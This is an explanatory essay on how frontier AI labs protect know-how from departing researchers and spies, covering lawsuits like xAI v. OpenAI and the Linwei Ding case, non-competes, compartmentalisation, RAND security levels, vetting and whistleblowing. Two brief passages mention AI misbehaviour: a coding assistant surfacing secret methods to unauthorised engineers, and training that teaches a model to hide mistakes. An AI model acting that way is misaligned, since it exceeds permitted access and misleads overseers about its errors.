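The best-known example is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond ran PepsiCo's business in California and knew its pricing and distribution plans for the coming year. In November 1994 he accepted a senior job at Quaker Oats, whose Gatorade competed with a PepsiCo sports drink. He had signed a confidentiality agreement but no non-compete. A federal court barred him from starting the job until the following May, and an appeals court agreed. The judges compared PepsiCo to a coach whose player had joined the opposing team with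 the playbook just before a big game. They also thought Redmond and Quaker had not been fully honest about the move, which counted against them.

The argument would suit an AI lab well. Suppose its head of pretraining leaves to run pretraining at a rival, knowing which methods the lab will use in its next model. Even if she meant to keep every secret, she would have to decide whether her new team should use the same methods.

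California rejected the doctrine in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002). Douglas Whyte, a sales executive, had left one lock maker for another that also sold to Home Depot. According to Beck Reed Riden, the court reasoned that accepting the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete, which California doesn't allow.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act also does not let a federal court prevent someone from taking a job. The court may set conditions on the job, but they must be based on evidence that the person threatens to misuse secrets and "not merely on the information the person knows". So even outside California, a lab that relies on this law needs evidence of what the researcher has done or plans to do.

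### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

Xuechen Li, an engineer at xAI, accepted an offer from OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI says he uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account before he left. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accuses him of breaking his confidentiality agreement, misappropriating trade secrets, breaking a California law on computer access, and fraud.

Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order five days later. Such an order is meant to prevent harm quickly, before trial, and an employer can get one by showing, among other things, that it will probably win. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Lin signed with some changes, required Li to hand over his devices and online accounts for examination. It also barred him from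 working on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing the subject with their employees, until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its confidential information.

This was a severe restriction for a California court to impose, but it applied only until xAI confirmed that the files had been deleted. Li could then have worked on ChatGPT using everything he remembered, had OpenAI not withdrawn its offer.

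The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to his court filings. He then refused to answer many of xAI's questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Judge Lin let him invoke that right question by question.

xAI says Li admitted taking the code, according to heise online's *No plausible claim*. By June 2026 he had denied wrongdoing and xAI's suit against him was separate from its case against OpenAI, The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* reports. Prosecutors are not publicly known to have charged him, and no final ruling against him is known. xAI has therefore persuaded a judge that it had a strong enough claim for emergency protection, but hasn't publicly proved its case.

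### Why xAI lost against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI itself in September 2025. It pointed to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at about the same time and alleged that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had copied source code. An expanded version of the complaint added that a former finance executive had taken a confidential plan for data centres. Several of the employees had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

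Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). For the case to proceed, xAI had to allege facts suggesting that OpenAI had encouraged the theft, or had itself acquired or used the secrets. Allegations that new employees had taken files before they arrived were not enough.

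Tishler points out that the restraining order against Li had made this harder. xAI had kept him out of OpenAI, so it had no basis for claiming that he had used its code there.

Lin gave xAI until 17 March to file a new complaint. The company asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but she refused because it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new complaint focused on what Li had allegedly told OpenAI while it was recruiting him.

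On 15 June Lin dismissed that version too, this time without letting xAI amend it. She held that asking a recruit to talk about past work isn't the same as encouraging the theft of trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have revealed anything confidential.

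The dismissals leave open whether OpenAI learned anything from xAI, because the case ended before trial on the ground that xAI's allegations would not have been enough even if they were true. The June ruling still matters for hiring in general, because labs routinely ask candidates what they have worked on. An interviewer who asks an open question and hears a secret may be hard to hold responsible, and the candidate who answers is taking a bigger risk than the lab.

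### What did Linwei Ding take from Google?

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the data centres that train its large models. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account. The number was more than 500 in the first indictment and more than 1,000 in a later one, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Prosecutors said he had pasted information into a notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs before uploading them.

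The files Ding took described the machines Google uses to train models rather than its training methods. They covered its TPU chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese startup, and then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. One Zhisuan document said the company had experience with Google's platform and just needed to "replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said an intern scanned Ding's badge at Google to make him appear to be in the office while he was in China.

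To convict someone of stealing trade secrets under federal law, prosecutors must prove that the person knowingly took a secret, meant it to benefit someone other than the owner, and knew that this would harm the owner. They don't have to show that anyone used the secret. Economic espionage, a more serious crime, also requires that the person intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents.

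In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of each crime. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). But on 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that, between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding had known or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme only in late 2023, months after the uploads.

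The seven trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He said the standard range of zero to six months didn't reflect how serious the theft was. That range depends heavily on the victim's financial loss, so the court probably didn't attribute a large, measurable loss to Ding. His lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement.

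Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the US government imposed sanctions in October on five Chinese entities tied to him. The jury found that Ding stole Google's secrets, but not that a Chinese company built anything with them. The sanctions add nothing to those findings, because the government can impose them without a trial.

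### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other

A newer dispute is about consumer devices rather than AI models. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, and accused them of misappropriating hardware secrets, which they deny. OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* reports that OpenAI says a man who worked at OpenAI for six months between two periods at Apple gave Apple OpenAI's confidential plans. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple* reports that he allegedly moved more than 100 files to a personal account, and that Apple says it has found no evidence for OpenAI's claims. No court has decided either side's claims.

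### Files leave evidence and memories seldom do

Courts have restrained or punished two engineers in these AI cases, and both allegedly copied files. Copying leaves records that investigators can find, such as the date of an upload and the account that received it. The table compares copied files with other things a researcher might bring to a new lab. It is a rough guide because the law varies by place.

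| What the researcher brings | How courts would probably treat it | What the old lab could show |
|---|---|---|
| Good judgement about experiments | As her own skill | Only that she is good at her job |
| The memory that an experiment failed | Possibly as a secret | That she knew the result, but rarely that the rival skipped the experiment because of her |
| An unpublished setting that she remembers | As a trade secret, if the lab guarded it | Very little, unless it can see the rival's code or messages |
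| Copied files | As trade secrets, if the lab guarded them | Download records, cloud accounts and the contents of her devices |

A secret that a researcher carries in her memory can still leave a trace after she moves. If she writes to her new colleagues that her old lab raised the share of code in its training data halfway through training, her message could become evidence. But the old lab would need a good enough case to get access to the rival's messages, and xAI never reached that stage.

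Even if a lab can prove that somebody took its files, it may be unable to prove that a rival used them. In older industries, the product itself can contain evidence of copying. Tishler describes a software case in which a competitor's program had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's, which suggested that somebody had copied the code. The self-driving company WeRide accused former executives of using its code at a new company. The new company demonstrated advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after one of the executives had left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. The court granted a preliminary injunction.

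Similar evidence would be less convincing between frontier labs. They already have skilled teams and often release better models, so a sudden improvement would be weak evidence of copying. Two labs may also arrive at the same method independently or from the same published paper. A shared bug would still be suspicious, but a researcher could rewrite a short algorithmic secret in an hour without copying the original code.

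### Do non-competes help or hurt innovation?

A lab that can't keep its discoveries from rivals has less reason to pay for them. Suppose it spends $50 million testing ten training methods and only one works. A rival could hire a researcher who knows which one for $10 million and avoid most of that cost. If this happened often, labs might spend less on research or tell fewer employees about the results.

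Supporters of free movement reply that knowledge is more useful when it spreads, and that people with new ideas must be able to leave employers who don't want them. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston. The evidence for this is mixed, because the two regions differ in many other ways. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, 2006) found that computer workers changed employers more often in California than in other technology centres. But Californians in other industries weren't more mobile, as would be expected if the law were the whole explanation.

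Michigan provides a better test because in 1985 it repealed its ban on non-competes, apparently by accident, as part of a reform of competition law. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) compared inventors there with those in states that kept their bans. Michigan's inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers, and the effect was stronger for specialists in narrow technical fields. Frontier AI researchers are specialists of this kind, so a non-compete might restrict them more than it would most employees.

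Both sides of the dispute are partly right about investment. Jeffers (2024) found that when American states enforced non-competes more strictly, the change led existing companies in knowledge-intensive industries to invest more, but fewer people started new companies. Conti (2014) found that companies in states with strict enforcement chose riskier research projects, perhaps because employees were less likely to leave and take successful results with them.

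But the extra investment doesn't seem to make up for the loss. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, found that a typical increase in the enforceability of noncompetes reduced patents, weighted by later citations, by 16% to 19% over the next ten years. Public companies invested more but still innovated less. The economists also checked whether companies were relying on secrecy instead of applying for patents, and concluded that the decline was a real loss of innovation.

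These results favour free movement for the economy as a whole, but a lab may still be better off with a non-compete. Unlike most of the companies in the studies, frontier labs seldom patent their training methods, and their experiments cost far more, so the effect on their willingness to invest could be larger.

Researchers' freedom to leave and start a rival has already affected competition in AI. Anthropic's founders started the company within months of leaving OpenAI. An enforceable one-year non-compete would have forced them to wait or work on something else, which would have given OpenAI more time and left customers with one fewer strong provider to choose from.

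In California, where companies can't use non-competes, trade-secret suits may serve some of the same purpose. Lawyers told Law360 (*In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*) that AI companies increasingly bring such suits against competitors and former employees. When xAI asked for six months to investigate its claims against OpenAI, OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, according to Bloomberg Law. Even a weak case can put a researcher through months of worry and leave her with large legal bills, which could discourage her colleagues from leaving. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can order a company that sued in bad faith to pay the other side's legal fees, but Tishler says such awards are rare.

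None of these studies measured what happens when knowledge reaches a rival government. A non-compete offers little protection against this, since a British court can't easily stop someone from working in Beijing. Governments have to rely on export rules and criminal law instead, and Ding's case shows how hard it can be to prove that a theft was meant to help a foreign state.

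## What can a lab do to protect itself, and at what cost?

The law does little about what a departing researcher remembers, so a lab has to protect most of its know-how itself. Its two main methods work against each other. If it writes knowledge down and shares it widely, it loses less when somebody leaves, but each employee has more to take to a rival. Compartmentalisation limits what one person can take, but leaves fewer colleagues who could replace them.

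Suppose a lab has ten researchers and ten secrets, none written down. If each researcher knows a different secret, the lab can lose one when someone resigns, but a rival that hires that person learns only that one. Sharing every secret with all ten researchers keeps the lab from losing any when one of them resigns, but a rival that hires that person can then learn all ten.

There are also arrangements in between. Suppose each researcher independently has a 10% chance of leaving for a rival each year, and tells the rival everything she knows. Let *k* be the number of people who know each of the lab's 10 secrets. The lab loses a secret only if all *k* of them leave, so it can expect to lose 10 × 0.1^*k* secrets a year. A rival learns a secret if even one of them leaves, so the lab can expect to expose 10 × (1 − 0.9^*k*) secrets a year.

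| People who know each secret | Secrets lost per year, on average | Secrets exposed per year, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 2.7 |
| 10 | Almost none | 6.5 |

Telling a second person each secret prevents nine-tenths of the losses but nearly doubles the number of secrets exposed. Telling a third prevents few more losses and exposes almost one more secret a year, so this lab would probably tell only two people. In practice, researchers often follow departing colleagues, and two people who share a secret may well be close collaborators. A backup on another team is less likely to leave at the same time but may need longer to take over.

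A lab can avoid part of the conflict by writing a secret down and locking the document away until somebody needs it. This works for short algorithmic secrets and the results of failed experiments, but not for research taste.

### Preparing for a resignation

Overlapping roles are the most direct protection against loss. A lab can have two engineers take turns running the main training job, so that either could finish it alone. This leaves the second engineer less time for her own experiments.

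Good documentation records why the team made a choice and what it tried first, because the code already shows the choice itself. But if 500 researchers each spent 5% of their time on notes, the lab would give up the work of 25 people. That is more than twice the loss in the earlier invented example, where a star's departure was equivalent to losing about 12 ordinary researchers. Notes also help the people who stay, so this comparison slightly understates their value, but a lab would still be sensible to document its most fragile areas first.

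A succession plan names the person who would take over a job and lets that person make some of the job's decisions beforehand. Anthropic has detailed rules for who controls the company if its founders leave, but those rules don't settle who would choose its experiments if Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, left.

Labs also pay people to stay. Employees usually receive their shares gradually over several years, a process called vesting, and lose whatever hasn't vested if they resign. A rival can make up for that loss with a signing bonus of equal value, so vesting mainly raises the price of hiring a researcher away. Competition for recruits can weaken vesting further. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had dropped the waiting period before new employees' shares begin to vest.

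Vested shares give an employee no reason to stay, and one who has sold enough of them may no longer need a salary. Anthropic considered requiring all employees to sell shares through preset plans after its listing, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. The plans were meant to prevent insider trading, but a fixed schedule could also delay when employees feel rich enough to leave.

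### From protecting weights to protecting know-how

Labs promised to guard against insiders before anyone had published a detailed standard for doing so. In October 2023, OpenAI said it was investing in "insider threat safeguards" to protect its unreleased weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

The first widely used standard came from the American research organisation RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. They identified 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to a publication of the same title from Irregular, the security company run by co-author Dan Lahav. RAND advised labs to start at once by letting fewer people access the weights, setting up programmes against insider threats and hiring outsiders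 to stage mock attacks.

That advice is easier to follow for weights, which a lab can keep on a few guarded servers, than for ideas. RAND's companion study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 20 July 2026), added six kinds of attack to the original 38. One is the risk from former employees, who may not recognise that something they know is a secret. Another is elicitation, in which someone draws out information through friendly conversation, for example at a conference dinner. The 20 experts who took part were consistently most worried about attacks that work through people.

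The table shows how the rules for staff change from one level to the next. Each level includes the measures below it.

| Level | Whom it should stop | Main changes for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary computer security |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Need-to-know sharing, exit procedures, security training, protected ways to report concerns |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders | Formal compartments, background checks on new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
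| 4 | Most state operations | Limits on travel and remote work, reporting of relationships, review of publications |
| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Government clearance or an equivalent, no remote work on protected methods, possibly housing on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an invented researcher, Dr Chen, to illustrate the extra steps that compartments require. Dr Chen chooses training data and needs to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different mixes of data. In a lab without compartments, she asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, an authorised researcher writes the summary, and a monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the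 two teams.

At level 5 Dr Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators. Two researchers then write a summary in a secure building, a security officer checks it, and staff deliver it by hand. If the summary makes her think of a better question, she presumably has to start again.

Exit procedures are much cheaper. At level 2 the lab promptly cuts off a departing employee's access, recovers her devices, confirms that she has deleted company data from personal accounts and reminds her what she must keep secret. These steps can come too late. Linwei Ding copied Google's files for about a year while he still worked there, so a lab also needs to notice unusual copying by people who have given no sign of leaving.

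A lab's own AI tools can also bypass its internal limits on access. A coding assistant that can read all the lab's code might suggest a secret method to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it.

The experts broadly agreed on the two lowest levels and on the importance of insiders, but they disagreed about measures that slow research. Both sides mostly accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, so the dispute was over whether a particular lab's secrets justified the expense. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that decision to the labs. Only one of the 20 participants was there as an expert in AI research, so the study is a better guide to what might stop a spy than to how much security measures would slow a lab's research.

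### Helping employees who come under pressure

An outsider can extort an employee by persuading her to do a small favour that seems harmless, then telling her it was a serious breach and threatening to report her unless she does more. The threat works only if she is more afraid of her employer than of the outsider.

A lab can protect itself by promising that researchers who report pressure early will keep their jobs, even if they have already made a minor mistake. It could also pay for a lawyer, help their relatives move, or shift them to less sensitive work without cutting their pay. No frontier lab is known to have published a detailed policy of this kind.

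### What do the labs say they do now?

The best-known measures are OpenAI's, which the Financial Times reported in July 2025, citing unnamed people close to the company. The measures included stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). The effort began in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

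The company also used "information tenting", in which employees can work only on projects they have specific clearance for. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* gives the example of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, code-named Strawberry. People on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Tenting may have protected the training method, but Reuters still described Strawberry and its purpose in July 2024, two months before the release.

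Tenting also does not prevent distillation, the act that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of and that reportedly hastened the changes. Distillation requires only a model's outputs, which any customer can get. DeepSeek's success may still have convinced OpenAI's managers that a capable rival would make good use of whatever it learned.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published more about protecting weights than about protecting what people know. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to weights. A critic quoted in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses the company of quietly dropping a commitment to strong protection against insiders under that standard. The 2025 version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protecting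 weights at roughly RAND's level 3 for a model that had greatly accelerated AI research and level 4 for one that could fully automate it.

These accounts come from the companies themselves or from unnamed employees. An outsider can't tell from them how many people at any lab could explain its newest training method, which would be the most useful number for judging the risk.

### How much does secrecy slow research?

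OpenAI's tents frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, according to City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Nobody has published an estimate of how much collaboration slowed.

In his lecture *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman described how secrecy affected a group of young technicians on the wartime bomb project. They were doing calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what they were for, and took nine months to solve three problems. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them. They began to invent better methods and work at night without supervision, and they solved nine problems in the next three months. They were working nine times as fast, but not entirely because they knew the purpose, since they had also found a way to run several problems at once.

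Los Alamos was unusually open for a secret laboratory. Its scientific staff could attend regular talks about one another's work, although General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, preferred to tell people only what their own jobs required. This openness probably helped the Americans finish sooner, but it probably also helped Klaus Fuchs, who was already spying when he arrived, learn about parts of the bomb outside his own work.

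An AI lab can limit who sees its experiments, but two teams that don't know about each other's failures may both spend months on the same bad idea. Young researchers also develop taste partly by seeing which of their colleagues' ideas work, so a strict lab could end up with fewer people able to replace its best researchers. Roadmaps are a better place to start restricting access, because most researchers can do good work without knowing when the next model will come out.

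### The case for stricter vetting

A researcher who remembers a valuable secret can leak it without uploading anything that a monitoring system could detect, so the lab has to decide whether to trust her before she learns it. Vetting everyone could be fairly cheap. If a thorough check cost $5,000, checking 5,000 employees would cost $25 million, a quarter of the $100 million value that Dario Amodei put on some secrets that are only a few lines long.

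Employers have already hired people using false identities. KnowBe4, an American company that trains businesses in computer security, disclosed in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean who was using a stolen American identity. He had passed four video interviews and a background check, and the company caught him only when its software detected suspicious activity on his work laptop. An intelligence service can also train a real researcher for years before she applies to a lab.

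Some honest employees are more exposed to coercion than others. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work, and officials can pressure relatives in China whom an American lab cannot protect. A researcher who is completely loyal to her employer might still have to choose between it and her parents. Supporters of stricter vetting say a lab should learn about such a danger before giving a researcher its most valuable secrets.

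### The case against screening by nationality

Nationality is a very poor way to find the few dangerous people. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them from one country, and five employees are spies. Even if four of the spies come from that country, excluding everyone born there would remove 20% of the staff, including 996 innocent people, and leave one spy in the lab.

This would be very hard for American labs, because so many leading researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China. Anthropic told investors that government decisions on visas could affect its employees, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

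A ban on foreigners would also have worked badly at Los Alamos. It would have excluded Fuchs, but also Enrico Fermi, who was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor. It would have missed Theodore Hall, a physicist from New York who gave the Soviet Union bomb secrets at 19. Such a ban would also have missed the impostor at KnowBe4, who was American on paper.

A government that distrusts a researcher can drive their knowledge to the country it fears. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government accused him of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance, then kept him from leaving the country for five years. He went to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

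More recent evidence comes from the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States and found that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. The sample may overrepresent people who were already worried, and many who had thought about leaving may never do so. But a researcher who believes her employer suspects her because of where she was born is also less likely to report that a foreign official has contacted her brother.

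Another obstacle is that American law generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin, except for jobs that require a security clearance.

The better policy is to apply the same checks to everyone with access to the most valuable secrets. A lab can verify identities and past jobs, and ask about undisclosed employers, foreign funding and serious debts. Questions about relatives whom a government could threaten will still mostly affect immigrants. A lab can offer help to employees with such relatives before it considers restricting their work.

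Even this approach fails at RAND's highest level, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit certain secrets to people cleared by a single country. American clearances normally go only to citizens. A lab that wanted that much protection would have to move many of its researchers to other work or persuade the government to create a new kind of clearance.

### Whistleblowers and outside reviewers

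The tools that catch a spy can also catch an employee who reports a danger, since both may copy documents and contact outsiders. An employee who knows the lab records every file she opens may keep quiet.

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking a document about safety and security measures, and that he had shown it to three outside researchers for comment after checking it for anything sensitive. He also said he had earlier warned the board that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and that the human resources department had called his concern about Chinese espionage racist. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. Whichever account is right, a company that treats sharing documents with outside researchers as leaking will get less outside feedback on its work.

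Exit agreements can silence people who have already left. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares that had already vested. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the requirement. The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI labs, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter asking for a way to report risks anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts. They accepted that labs could keep protecting their trade secrets.

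The law now offers whistleblowers some protection. The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a person reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of law. That doesn't clearly help an employee who thinks a lawful experiment is dangerous. A California law in force since January 2026 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer who notices a problem while training a model may not be covered.

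Compartmentalisation can also keep employees from recognising a danger. Feynman described a wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where workers handled uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. A visiting physicist noticed the danger, and the army had to reveal part of the secret to make the plant safe. Similarly, an AI safety team that sees only the finished model might not learn that engineers had changed the training in a way that taught the model to hide mistakes.

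Outside reviewers create the same conflict, because each one is another person who could leak. The blogger thezvi expects Anthropic to accept "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who work inside the lab, even if its competitors don't. An evaluator who moved between labs could carry methods with them. A lab can reduce this risk by making evaluators wait before they join a competitor, and by letting them test models and read safety records without seeing the details of the training recipe. But if evaluators suspect that the recipe itself has made a model dangerous, they will need to see those details, and the lab will have to trust them as it trusts its senior researchers.

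## How far could one researcher's knowledge move the race?

Security measures slow research, so a lab needs some idea of how much time a rival would save by learning its secrets. Estimates differ mainly because people disagree about what drives AI progress. A researcher can take ideas to a rival but not computing power, so her knowledge matters more if progress depends mainly on ideas.

### The case that leaks decide who leads

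Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Lock Down the Labs* that American labs' algorithmic secrets would be worth at least as much to China as a tenfold increase in its computing power. The essay is part of *Situational Awareness*, a series he published in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him.

Aschenbrenner estimated that methods were improving fast enough for a lab to need only about a third as much computing each year to get the same result. At that rate, a lab that kept two years of improvements secret would be about 10 times as efficient as a rival that had made none, and after four years about 100 times as efficient. Leading labs had stopped publishing their methods, so he expected their lead over everyone else to grow. He guessed that American export controls on chips had raised Chinese labs' computing costs roughly threefold, in which case leaking one year's improvements would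 cancel out the increase.

He also thought that no amount of computing power could make up for not knowing some secrets. Labs were running out of text to train on, and he expected bigger models to stop getting better once labs had used it all. A rival would then be stuck, however many chips it had, until it found or stole the next approach.

Such an idea could easily leak. People at trading firms had told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, and he thought the same was true of many AI secrets. He wrote that thousands of people at the labs had access to the most important secrets, though perhaps only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. A Chinese lab could offer any of these people $100 million.

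Aschenbrenner's historical example is Enrico Fermi's test of whether graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. Fermi finished it in the autumn of 1940 and reluctantly agreed not to publish the result. A few months later, the German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite would absorb too many neutrons. The Germans had no other measurement to check his against, so they chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner says this mistake doomed the German bomb project. That is probably too strong, since the project also had far less money and staff than the American one, but Fermi's result alone would have corrected the mistake.

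Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or by the middle of 2026. No such leak is publicly known. Chinese labs did stay close behind the American ones, as he feared, but they may have done so without stealing anything.

### The case that computing matters more

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of a model's performance comes from its developer's private methods. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then treated each score as a sum of four parts:

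score = effect of computing + effect of release date + effect of developer + remainder

If a company's models regularly perform better than their compute and release dates would predict, the difference is the company's "secret sauce", which could include better training methods, cleaner data or good engineering.

At the frontier, computing power explained 80% to 90% of performance. Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model from the first year of the data, scored 30%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best from the last nine months, scored 85%. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much computing power, enough to account for the whole improvement.

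Differences in efficiency between developers mattered more for small models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as the typical small company. Microsoft, whose small Phi models are a well-known example of training on text written by other models, was near the top of this ranking, and DeepSeek was last among the ten main developers. This suggests that the measure captures something other than the secrets people worry about. Mertens and colleagues' estimates imply that OpenAI got about 4.6 times as much out of its computing as DeepSeek, but OpenAI's figure is so imprecise that the real difference could be zero.

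Efficiency also varied by a factor of more than 40 between models from the same company. Some of those models had specialised purposes, but the spread suggests that having a lab's methods doesn't guarantee a good result.

The study has two important weaknesses. Its computing figures for the large closed models are an outsider's estimates, although the main result held without those models. It also excludes ten reasoning models, including o1, which use the kind of new approach Aschenbrenner had in mind. With them included, frontier progress depended less on computing, though computing was still the largest factor.

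A second study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), found that only a few ideas mattered a great deal. It examined an earlier estimate that training had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers replaced modern components of a small language model with older ones to measure how much each had helped. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains from several changes predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement from combining them was 7.9-fold. A rival that hired one person for each change would therefore gain less than the separate results predict.

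On a logarithmic scale, two changes made up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They were the move from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and a better rule for balancing a model's size against the amount of training data. Google's researchers published both, so other labs could learn them without recruiting Google's staff or spying.

Both changes also helped more as models grew. The transformer needed about an eighth as much computing as an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. Such a secret is therefore more useful to a rival with a large cluster. It may also look unimpressive in a small test, so a rival could try it and give up. A researcher who has seen the results at large scale can tell her new employer to keep going.

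The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the estimates for frontier models depend on a very long extrapolation. The study also stops at 2023 and excludes reasoning and better training data. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, says in its newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* that better data may explain most of the recent gains. A researcher can describe how her lab filtered its data but can't reproduce the data from memory.

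These findings are more compatible with Aschenbrenner's argument than they seem. Mertens and colleagues explain how the frontier advanced over a period when the computing power behind it grew 5,000-fold. But two leading labs may have fairly similar computing power at the same moment, and in that case a method that doubles efficiency could decide which is ahead.

### How many months is an idea worth?

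A rough measure compares the idea with the field's normal rate of progress. Suppose that methods improve by a factor *g* each year, so that reaching a given capability takes *g* times less computing than it did a year earlier. After *T* months, efficiency has grown by a factor of *g*^(*T*/12). An idea that multiplies efficiency by *m* is worth the number of months the field would normally need to improve that much:

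*g*^(*T*/12) = *m*, so *T* = 12 × ln *m* / ln *g*

An idea that halves the computing needed has an *m* of 2. If *g* is 3, the idea is worth 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months. If *g* is 16, it is worth only 3 months, because the field would soon have made the same progress without it.

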